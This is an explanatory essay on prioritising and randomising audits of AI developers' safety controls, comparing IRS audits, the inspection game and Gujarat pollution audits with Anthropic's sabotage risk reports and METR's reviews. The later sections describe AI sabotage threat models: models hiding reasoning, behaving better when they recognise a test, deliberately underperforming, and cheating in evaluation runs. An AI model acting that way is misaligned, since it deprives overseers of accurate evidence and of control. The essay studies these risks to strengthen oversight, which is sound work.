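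AI auditors can therefore meet one of these conditions by deciding what their ranking should predict. Some also partly meet the condition about private knowledge. But they lack a record of past outcomes, and most lack good data. They have reason to use a ranking to decide what to check first, but not to exempt a control indefinitely because it once passed.

Auditors can build this into the priority rule by raising *p*, the chance that a control is defective, as time passes. If a working control has a 3% chance of breaking each month and nobody checks it, the chance that it is defective reaches 31% after a year and 52% after two. Auditors can also set a latest date for re-checking each key control, whatever its score. They will still learn little about the controls they rank low and leave for later, which is one reason to choose a few checks at random.

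## Tax audits: learning from results and keeping some checks random

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a tiny share of tax returns. It audited 0.3% of filers for tax year 2021, according to *What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi, 2026). It aims most audits at returns that look suspicious, but since tax year 2001 its National Research Program has also audited a random sample of individual returns. The IRS uses the random audits to find what it would otherwise miss. AI auditors could miss problems in the same way when they revise a plan as results come in.

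### Audits by score and audits by chance

The IRS uses targeted audits, known as operational audits, to collect unpaid tax. It chooses many of them using a statistical score that predicts how likely an audit is to change a taxpayer's bill significantly. Examiners then usually look at particular issues on the return, such as one large deduction.

For the random audits, the IRS groups returns by income, business activity and tax credits, and draws some from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. The results help the IRS estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, which it projected at $696 billion for tax year 2022. They also provide the data for the score. The IRS does not use its operational audits to update the score, although it carries out far more of them (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward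 Maximization and Population Estimation*).

The IRS has good reason to be wary of learning only from audits that its risk score selected. Suppose few online sellers cheated five years ago, so the score rates them as low risk and restaurants as high risk. The IRS audits 1,000 restaurants and no online sellers. It learns whether restaurants still underpay, but not whether online sellers have started to cheat. If it based a new score on those audits, it would keep auditing restaurants. Auditing another 1,000 restaurants would not help it detect cheating by online sellers, but a few random audits of those sellers would.

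Exploiting means choosing what looks best on current evidence, and exploring means choosing something else to learn about it. Like the IRS in the example, an auditor of AI systems who only exploits can't correct wrong guesses about the controls that go unchecked. If the auditor guesses that a control has a 5% chance of being defective and therefore never checks it, the guess will still be 5% years later, even if the true figure is 30%.

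Random selection removes bias from the IRS's choice of returns, but examiners can still miss errors in the returns they check. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS corrects for this with a statistical adjustment, which raises its estimate of the tax lost each year through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. If the adjustment is right, examiners find only about half of the underreported tax. Likewise, an auditor of AI systems who picks a monitoring system at random still needs the skill to notice if it is broken.

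### How the random sample shrank

Random audits are easy to cut because they cost money now and their benefit comes later. The IRS drew about 45,000 returns for its first random sample in 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015. Citing a lack of resources, it then reduced the sample to about 4,000 for 2017 and 1,500 for 2020. IRS officials told GAO that smaller samples make the tax gap estimate less certain and may make it harder to measure particular kinds of income. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but now includes fewer than 500.

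The results also arrive late. The IRS did not publish its estimate for 2014–2016 until October 2022. In *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress that it would not have reliable data on compliance with the new deductions for tips and overtime before they expire at the end of 2028. Many AI systems would be out of use before such slow results arrived, so random checks of AI controls have to be small and quick.

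For tax year 2019, the IRS began using AI models to select returns for its research audits. The models predict how likely each return is to be wrong and by how much. The IRS then draws 1,500 returns from groups that differ in how much they might reveal about kinds of error that are new or haven't been seen recently. It picks at random within each group, so every return has some chance of selection. In most years it adds 2,500 returns on which it expects large changes. This divides the research audits between exploring and exploiting. However, GAO found that the IRS dropped the old method before evaluating the new one and had no plan for evaluating it.

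More recent cuts have affected both kinds of audit. The IRS had lost 19% of its staff by October 2025, according to Holtzblatt. It opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than the year before, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency's main research group also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Officials warned that fewer audits would leave less data to train the models that select returns, according to FedScoop. Cutting audits therefore loses revenue and may also make an agency worse at choosing which returns to audit.

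### One method for finding tax and measuring the gap

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They wanted to find as much unpaid tax as possible while also producing an unbiased estimate of the average amount unpaid, meaning one that would be right on average if the IRS repeated the selection many times. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows for a year with K audits:

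1. Train a model on past audits to predict how much tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. If desired, set aside a few of the highest predictions for certain audit. Let m be the number of audits left.
3. Rescale the other predictions with a formula that keeps them in the same order. One setting, α, determines how much the selection favours high predictions. A low α makes it almost random.
4. Group returns with similar rescaled predictions into bins, each containing at least m returns.
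5. Give each bin a probability, π, in proportion to its average rescaled prediction. A minimum probability can ensure that the selection never neglects a low-risk bin.
6. Draw a bin according to these probabilities, then a return at random from that bin. Repeat until there are m returns.
7. After the audits, estimate the average unpaid tax, giving each result more weight the less likely its return was to be chosen.
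8. Add the results to the training data, update the model and start again the next year.

The weights in step 7 remove the bias that targeting would otherwise cause. With m audits, each return in a bin of N returns that has probability π is selected with probability p = mπ/N. For example, with 600 audits and a bin of 3,000 returns that has probability 0.1, p is 600 × 0.1 / 3,000 = 0.02, so each audited return from that bin represents 50 returns.

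A smaller invented case shows why the weighting works. Ten risky returns each understate tax by $4,000 and 90 ordinary ones each understate it by $200, so the true average is $580. An examiner audits five returns of each kind. The simple average of the ten results is $2,100, which is far too high. But each risky return in the sample represents two returns, and each ordinary one represents 18. The weighted total is therefore 5 × 2 × $4,000 + 5 × 18 × $200 = $58,000, or $580 for each of the 100 returns.

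Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated the audited returns as the whole population, because the IRS already knew the audit result for each one. For each year, they had every method select 600 returns from the same pool of over 10,000. Audit results became available after a delay, so selections for 2008 could use only results from 2006, and selections for the first two years were random. They repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

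| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, setting with the most revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a bonus for uncertainty | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
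| Highest predictions plus some random audits, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied from one subset to another (their standard deviation). Purely random audits found less than a third as much tax as any other method. The differences in revenue among the other methods were within the range of uncertainty. The steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much tax as random selection, and its estimates varied 1.7 times as much.

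Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions, or pure exploitation, found slightly more tax than any other method. Henderson and colleagues suggest that this method explored by accident, because its predictions were often wrong and the mix of returns changed every year. It also began with two years of random audits. Auditors of AI systems usually don't have random audits to start from, so this result is weak evidence that they can do without exploring.

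The bonus for uncertainty was meant to encourage exploration. It led to more audits of people with high incomes but did not increase the amount of tax found. Predictions for these people may have been uncertain because their tax bills vary so much, in which case more audits would not have improved the predictions much. An AI auditor who is unsure about a control should first ask whether checking it would resolve the uncertainty.

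Adding a random share of about 10% reduced the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%, for perhaps 5% less revenue, which is a good trade. The resulting estimate also has a smaller typical error, an advantage that Henderson and colleagues give little weight. Combining bias and spread in the usual way gives an error of about √(6.1² + 7.5²), or 10%, in a single year, compared with about 25% for the steadier version of their own method. They consider estimates that may be biased unacceptable for many public uses, and federal guidance has required unbiased ones. This is reasonable, because larger samples reduce spread but may not reduce bias. With only 600 audits a year, though, the biased estimate would usually be closer to the truth.

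An AI auditor has far fewer than 600 checks and no model trained on thousands of results, so copying the whole method would make little sense. If a fifth of a developer's controls were defective, 20 random checks could easily find anywhere from one to seven defects. The auditor can still give every control some chance of selection and record that chance. Later auditors could then combine results from several years or developers without mistaking the controls that auditors chose to check for typical ones.

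### Moving on after clean results

When there are few results, an auditor can update the estimate of each control's defect rate directly with Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence. Suppose a developer runs its misuse filter in dozens of separately configured versions of a product. The filter's defect rate is the share of versions in which it is off or badly set up. Before checking any of them, the auditor expects about one in five to be defective and describes this belief with a Beta(1, 4) distribution.

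The two numbers work like counts from earlier checks, as if the auditor had already found one defective version and four sound ones. The mean is the first number divided by their sum, or 1/5 = 0.20. Each defective version the auditor finds adds one to the first number, and each sound one adds one to the second.

| Result of ten checks | New belief | Mean defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defects | Beta(1, 14) | 0.07 |
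| One defect | Beta(2, 13) | 0.13 |
| Three defects | Beta(4, 11) | 0.27 |

After ten clean checks, the mean estimate of the defect rate falls by two-thirds, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 20% falls from 41% to 4%. The priority rule can use this mean as *p*, the chance that the next version is defective, so the value of one more check also falls by two-thirds.

Suppose a second control has a *p* of 0.10 and is equally important and as quick to check. The auditor should start with the filter, but after six clean checks its estimated rate is 1/11, or 0.09, and the auditor should switch to the second control. If one of ten checks finds a defect, the filter's estimated rate is still 0.13 and the auditor should keep checking it. If a failure of the filter would do ten times as much harm as a failure of the second control, the auditor should keep checking the filter even after ten clean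 checks.

This calculation treats a clean check as proof that the version is sound. If each check finds only half of all defects, as the IRS's adjustment suggests for its examiners, ten clean checks lower the estimate only to about 0.11. The filter then still ranks slightly ahead of the second control, so an auditor who assumes perfect detection will stop checking it too soon.

Ten checks should count as separate evidence only if their results could have differed. If all ten versions copy their settings from the same file, checking them all tells the auditor little more than checking one. The auditor should also give less weight to results from before a major change to the filter.

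The auditor's starting belief matters most when there are few results. An auditor who began with Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 0.05, might never check the filter and so never find out that the belief was wrong. An occasional random check protects against a bad first guess. The developer may also work out that the auditor is about to move on, which Bayes' rule doesn't account for, and random checks deal with that too.

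### Why predictable audits invite neglect

Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. Suppose a developer saves g by neglecting a control, for instance by no longer testing the filter after each update. If an auditor catches the neglect, it costs the developer F, perhaps through a lost contract. When the auditor checks the control with probability q, the developer's expected gain from neglect is:

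**(1 − q) × g − q × F**

The developer therefore gains from neglecting a control when q, the chance that the control is checked, is less than g / (g + F). With g = 1 and F = 9, this threshold is 10%.

Suppose the developer has 50 such controls and the auditor can check ten a year. If the auditor always takes the top ten from a ranking that the developer can guess, the developer gains by neglecting the other 40, which have no chance of being checked. Drawing all ten at random gives each control a 20% chance, so the developer never gains by neglecting one, but the auditor can't concentrate on the most important controls. A compromise is to check the four most important ones every year and draw six at random from the other 46, which gives each of those a 13% chance.

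The compromise fails if checks often miss neglect. If a check has only a 50% chance of detecting it, the developer's risk of being caught is half of q, and the threshold for q doubles to 20%. Making checks more reliable can therefore deter as much neglect as making them more frequent.

The size of the penalty matters just as much. If the only penalty for being caught is an embarrassing paragraph in a report, F might be no larger than g, and the threshold would be 50%. An auditor with ten checks could then deter neglect of fewer than 20 of the 50 controls. Random checks are a much stronger deterrent when a customer, insurer or regulator acts on the result.

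In the full game, the auditor also chooses whether to check, and would rather skip a check that would find nothing. If the developer maintains every control, the auditor is tempted to stop checking, and the developer can then start neglecting controls again. An auditor can avoid this cycle by committing in advance to a rate of random checks. The auditor can publish the rate but should keep the targets secret.

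Payment can undermine that commitment. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market in which AI companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to develop systems safely. If governments reward auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies, companies that face a good auditor behave well, so good auditors catch too few to recover the cost of their expertise. The paper proposes paying auditors whether or not they catch an unsafe company, unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. This result is theoretical and depends on the government being able to discover such misses, but it gives a reason not to judge random checks by how many defects they find, since an effective deterrent will leave few to find.

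The inspection game assumes that the developer knows roughly how likely a check is, weighs its gains and losses, and neglects controls on purpose. Taxpayers may not fit this description. Henderson and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether taxpayers know their chance of an audit and that studies disagree about how much audits deter. They left deterrence out of their model, but point out that deterrence requires some uncertainty, because people who know they won't be audited may stop complying.

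An AI developer probably knows its chances of being checked better than a taxpayer does, because it can see the auditors at work and may have helped negotiate what they examine. But many controls fail because staff are busy or make mistakes, and the threat of an audit does less to prevent these failures. Random checks help with them mainly by sometimes finding them.

### Random checks when there are few audits

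The case against random checks is stronger for AI than for tax. The IRS can learn about well over 100 million returns from a sample of a few thousand. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a team like Apollo Research's at OpenAI might check about seventeen controls. If 10% of those checks were random, that would be fewer than two, which would reveal little about the other controls. Each would also replace a targeted check that might have found a serious defect. Griffiths and colleagues' study of English hospitals showed how poor a risk score can be, but an AI auditor with good reason to suspect a particular control should still select it deliberately.

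The value lost by adding a random check depends on what it replaces. In the earlier example with five controls and 100 days, the best plan was to audit isolation, the release decision and weight security, for a total value of 17.65. The auditor could keep the first two and draw the third at random from weight security, the classifiers and the capability evaluation, which are worth 5.00, 3.60 and 4.32. Any of the three would fit into the remaining time. The expected value of the plan falls to 16.96, a loss of only 4%. Every control then has at least a one-in-three chance of an audit, and the developer can't predict which of the three the auditor will choose. Replacing isolation, which is worth 9.45, would reduce the plan's value much more. Auditors should therefore choose at random only between options of similar value.

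Most random checks can be much smaller than a full audit of a control. An auditor who is already examining the misuse filter could read the 100 conversations that the filter scored as most suspicious out of a day's 10,000, plus another 100 drawn at random from the remaining 9,900. The suspicious ones are more likely to contain serious attempts at misuse, but only the random ones show how often the filter misses something it scored as harmless. If two of the random 100 contain help that the filter should have blocked, the best estimate for the 9,900 is 198. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 24 to 700, but even 24 would justify a closer look.

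This kind of sampling is poor at finding very rare events. If one conversation in 100,000 would help someone build a weapon, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.1% chance of including one. Auditors still have to attack the filter themselves to test whether it stops rare, catastrophic misuse. Random samples are better at revealing common failures that make a catastrophe more likely, such as missing approvals, alerts that nobody read, or products that run without the filter.

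An auditor can also draw a few systems at random from the developer's records of computing use and check whether each has the controls that company policy requires. Or the auditor can pick ten factual claims at random from a safety document and trace each back to its evidence. If the developer's staff expect the auditor to look only at the main claims, they have less reason to be careful with the others.

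Random audits also take up the time of people who have done nothing wrong. In Henderson and colleagues' test, 53% of random audits found less than $200, and other research suggests that they can make taxpayers less compliant afterwards. This matters less for a large AI company than for a household, but the company's engineers will cooperate more willingly if a random check takes them an hour instead of a week.

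The auditor, not the developer, must draw the sample, and must draw it from a complete list. If the developer's logs omit one customer's traffic, even a random sample cannot include that customer's conversations. The auditor should therefore compare the logs with a record kept for another purpose, such as customers' bills. Ideally, the developer should also hand over or lock the logs before learning which entries the auditor has drawn, so that nobody can alter them first.

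## Anthropic's risk reports: a developer assesses itself and outsiders check

Auditors can't rank or sample a developer's controls until someone describes them, and usually only the developer's own staff can. Internal auditors collect what staff know through control self-assessments. Bruce McCuaig, general auditor of the oil company Gulf Canada, developed the method in 1987. A legal settlement required the company to report on its internal controls, and its oil and gas reserves were hard to estimate through traditional audits.

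### How a self-assessment works

Staff first write down how each control works and how someone could test it. They then discuss the controls in a workshop, sometimes with an independent facilitator, or fill in questionnaires separately. Gulf Canada let people vote anonymously, so an employee could report a failing control without contradicting the boss in front of colleagues.

Staff usually rate how likely each control is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. This gives an audit plan a first ranking of the controls and a list of the ones that worry the people who run them. It can also alert auditors to problems that records seldom show, such as poor morale.

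The people giving the ratings benefit from good ones, and they may keep quiet about problems if managers dislike bad news. Self-assessment also works less well in organisations with high staff turnover or frequent change, such as most AI developers.

The scoring can also rank unlikely catastrophes too low. Many organisations rate likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A very unlikely catastrophe then scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a trivial fault that happens all the time and less than a moderate problem at 3 × 3 = 9. Auditors of AI developers are mostly looking for unlikely catastrophes, so they should use staff ratings as evidence about likelihood and estimate the harm themselves.

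### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's risk reports are self-assessments on a much larger scale. Staff write a long argument about how dangerous the company's models are, and reviewers comment on it. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was published in October 2025 as practice for arguments that Anthropic's safety policy would require for more capable models. It concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might corrupt the training data of future models.

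The report covered nine routes to such an outcome and the obstacles on each. It also made the general claims that Claude Opus 4, the main model it examined, was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed the report, with access to the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). Both accepted the conclusion but doubted parts of the argument.

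METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what the outsiders saw. They received the full report, a draft of the internal team's review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a decision that the model had not crossed a danger threshold. They could also ask Apollo Research what it had observed when testing an early version of the model.

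METR then wrote what it calls an assurance checklist, which lists the assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. METR asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, whether staff had ever seen it underperform in tests on purpose, and whether METR knew about every feature that could make the model much more capable. METR has not published Anthropic's answers.

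To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. This was a good design because those employees could not simply repeat the official answer. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. This is weak evidence, because if one in five relevant employees would have contradicted an answer, interviewing one at random would miss the problem 80% of the time. Interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time.

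METR achieved more by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. METR ran no tests, but it picked this important answer and asked for the details behind it. Anthropic's staff then investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised the report.

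METR could not check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR took many other statements on good faith, and acknowledged that its process would not withstand a developer that tried to game it.

METR agreed with the first general claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It mainly objected that a model might hide bad motives without ever reasoning about them in writing, so the absence of suspicious reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4. The final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier version.

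### One survey behind two conclusions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explains that it was getting harder to show that its models were below the threshold at which its policy would require such an argument. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read a draft of the internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. They again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they had two major disagreements with the argument.

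One of METR's doubts concerned Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and METR thought Anthropic had not examined this enough. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. When METR measured the models' abilities itself, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although its methods for the two models were not identical. The report relied on Anthropic's tests for its conclusions about three of its eight routes to catastrophe, so METR's doubts weakened all three conclusions.

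The other disagreement was about how Anthropic had shown that the model's abilities were limited. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR dropped three of the issues it had raised after Anthropic privately sent more information. Anthropic also admitted that its experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out a side task was flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. That seems right, since an error in one experiment is evidence about how carefully the company ran the others.

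METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version of the report that Anthropic had revised in response to the first review. METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones, but both major disagreements remained.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covers several kinds of risk, also used the survey of 16 employees as the main evidence for its claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey closely. For the review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up with participants, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of its own research.

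The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three employees answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. When Anthropic contacted those five, four changed their answers and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) counted this as a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

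The follow-up was a bigger problem than the miscount. Anthropic says the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure. But some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, and nobody asked them again. Rechecking only the alarming answers can only make the result more reassuring, so an organisation should also recheck a random sample of the reassuring ones. The direct messages also show that the organisers could identify participants, whereas Gulf Canada's voters were anonymous.

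The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 45%.

METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and several months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone, so it gave separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the evidence. Other auditors should do the same, because someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not learn that Anthropic's evidence had failed to convince it.

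For the sabotage report, METR also cited weeks of public use without a major incident, but that evidence is weaker here. People would probably notice if a model could do a researcher's job, but they might not notice a hidden tendency that the model had not yet had reason to act on. This evidence is also unavailable before release, or for a model that stays inside the company.

### When Anthropic must let outsiders in

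The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. It requires outside review only if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version of a report that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusion, and the report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

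Anthropic's own executives and governing bodies decide whether a report meets these conditions. A heavily redacted report on a slightly less capable model needs no outside review, and neither does a fully published report on a model that could replace every researcher. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review.

If a review takes place, Anthropic chooses the reviewer with the Trust's approval. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and receives the report with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the process. METR had worse terms earlier in 2026, because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and its checks led to only one change, a less revealing wording of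 one minor issue.

The policy asks for public comments within 30 days. METR (2026) published its reviews of the sabotage report 29 days after starting, but it needed 63 days for the single section on automated research and 69 for the pilot. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" on follow-up questions, but it does not promise access to staff, logs or systems.

The next risk report came out in August 2026. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the report is 186 pages long and raises its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Trust had not asked for an outside review, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should ask for one next time at the latest. METR had reviewed one section of the February report as part of a pilot, so outside reviews can happen without being required.

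The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and now rated the past risk higher than it had at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the unfiltered traffic came from contractors. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on these weapons, but even a careful reader could easily have missed the gap, because finding it required comparing the conversations that should have passed through the filter with those that did.

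### Choosing which claims to verify

In notes on third-party risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes two jobs that people often confuse. Some outsiders generate facts, for instance by attacking a filter and counting how often they get through. Others analyse whether the facts a developer presents support its conclusion. He classes METR's sabotage review as analysis. METR has also generated facts at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent weeks testing the software that monitors AI agents.

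Shlegeris thinks the two jobs need different skills, may suit different organisations, and that outsiders will need to generate only a small share of the relevant facts. If so, it matters a great deal which facts they choose. An analyst can help with that choice by working backwards from the developer's conclusion:

1. List the claims the conclusion depends on. To test whether a claim belongs on the list, suppose it is false and see whether the conclusion still holds.
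2. For each claim, record who produced the evidence and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.
3. Mark the claims that rest only on the developer's word, and send the people who generate facts to those first.

METR asked for something like the first step in 2025, when it suggested that Anthropic say which evidence would change its conclusion if that evidence proved wrong. The table applies the steps to four claims about Opus 4.6. The last column has suggestions for what an auditor might do next.

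| Claim | Anthropic's evidence | Outside evidence | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do a junior researcher's job | Mainly a survey of 16 employees | METR's tests; months of public use | Repeat METR's tests on the next model before release |
| Tests would reveal dangerous goals | Simulated scenarios and other tests | Minor misbehaviour the tests missed | Measure how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test |
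| Training does not reward seeking power | An automated scan of training tasks, which failed on 4% of them | None beyond Anthropic's answers to METR | Examine a random sample of tasks, including some from the 4% |
| Training changed little after Opus 4.5 | A private description of the changes | METR's ability tests, which suggested larger changes | Compare the training records of both models |

The survey is the weakest evidence in the second column, but METR had already tested the same claim in another way, so an auditor of this model could spend the time better on other claims than on improving the survey. The third claim deserves more attention because only Anthropic has looked at the training tasks, and the second does too because many of the report's conclusions depend on it.

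An auditor can decide which claim to check first by calculating how much the overall risk would rise if each claim were wrong. In an invented example, a developer puts the chance that its model has dangerous goals at 2%, the chance that such a model would pass the developer's tests at 5%, and the chance that monitoring would then miss its sabotage at 10%. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 10,000. The auditor thinks the true figures could be as high as 4%, 50% and 30%. Replacing only the first figure with the auditor's doubles the risk, and replacing only the third triples it. Replacing only the second raises it tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, so the auditor should check the tests first.

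The second error could also cause the first. If the developer believes dangerous goals are rare because its tests seldom find any, poor tests make both figures too low. With 4% and 50%, the risk is 1 in 500. Auditors who check each claim separately will miss this connection, so the list should also show which claims share a source.

A developer may refuse to show the evidence for a claim on the list. The adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend gives the developer a reason to cooperate, but Shlegeris points out that it can also make ratings less credible. When the website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind lost confidence in the site's ratings. An auditor can avoid some of this loss of credibility by publishing a best estimate alongside the claims the developer would not let anyone check.

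Shlegeris also describes a problem with private evidence. When a reviewer reports that confidential information settled a concern, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. METR reduced the problem by marking where private answers had changed its mind. Readers still cannot check those answers, but they can see how much of the verdict depends on them.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

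In Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers tested the pollution board's inspectors, certain factories must also hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the board. The factories choose and pay the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the same team, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested another arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

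About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

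The old figures show that a clean report can be weak evidence that a plant is within the limit. Of all plants, 59% were over the limit, but only 7% were reported as over it. If those 7% really were over, the other 52% were among the 93% with clean reports. A plant with a clean report therefore had a 56% chance (52/93) of being over the limit, hardly lower than the 59% for all plants.

The experiment changed assignment, payment, rechecking and bonuses together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's policy covers only part of this package. It excludes reviewers with a financial stake in the company, but Anthropic still proposes the reviewer, and nobody rechecks a sample of the reviewer's work. If rechecking caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, the policy omits the most important part.

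The factory auditors in Gujarat are also an imperfect comparison for METR. They measured one plant after another and competed for customers, and the regulator seldom checked their reports. METR publishes long lists of disagreements under its own name, which an auditor trying to please a client would be unlikely to do. Still, it endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion in the 2025 pilot and in both early 2026 reports, and we can't tell from three agreements whether it would publish a strongly negative conclusion about a company whose cooperation it needs. A developer's report on itself deserves no more trust than the Gujarat audits unless someone checks it, because the factory auditors were at least formally independent.

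### How much to rely on a developer's own account

The first reason to rely on self-assessment is that a company's staff know more about its systems than outsiders do. Anthropic's staff found both the pressure on the model's reasoning and the gap in the filters, which outsiders could hardly have found without access to the company's records. Staff can also update their account every few months, while METR spent two months on one section. An outsider who ignored that account would have to spend scarce days learning how the company works.

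The same two discoveries also count against self-assessment, because both showed that Anthropic had been wrong about its own controls, in one case for eleven months. Staff and managers also gain from a reassuring result, and some small US companies declared their financial controls effective when they weren't.

A report can also steer auditors towards the questions its writers thought of, and auditors who only grade its claims would miss what it leaves out. METR noticed that the Opus 4.6 report no longer listed the pilot's assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale. If that assumption fails, the argument about sabotage at other companies becomes much weaker. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research, although partial automation could also speed up AI progress dramatically.

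Auditors can therefore usually accept a self-assessment's admission that a control failed and start asking how far the problem extends. But they should add any statement that a control works to the list of claims to check, much as nuclear inspectors check the figures that operators report. They should also spend some time looking for what the report omits, by checking what has disappeared since the previous report and asking staff which risks they left out.

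## AI models and medical devices that change between audits

AI developers update their systems so often that audit findings can soon go out of date. Gomez and colleagues put major releases of frontier models at roughly one every 110 days, with smaller changes in between. Makers of medical devices that use AI face a similar problem, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some of their changes in advance.

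### Why findings about learned systems age differently

Financial auditors can test an automated control once and skip later tests as long as its code stays the same. When ordinary software changes, a programmer can read the altered lines and work out which functions use them. So if someone edits the tax calculation in an invoicing program, an auditor can usually leave the login page out of the new tests.

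A language model has no separate parts that engineers can update one at a time. It produces every answer from the same weights, and further training adjusts many of them at once. If engineers train a chatbot to be more helpful with homework, it may also become more willing to answer questions about pathogens. Comparing the old and new weights would show which ones changed, but nobody can yet reliably predict from those changes how the answers will differ, so the auditor has to run the new version to find out.

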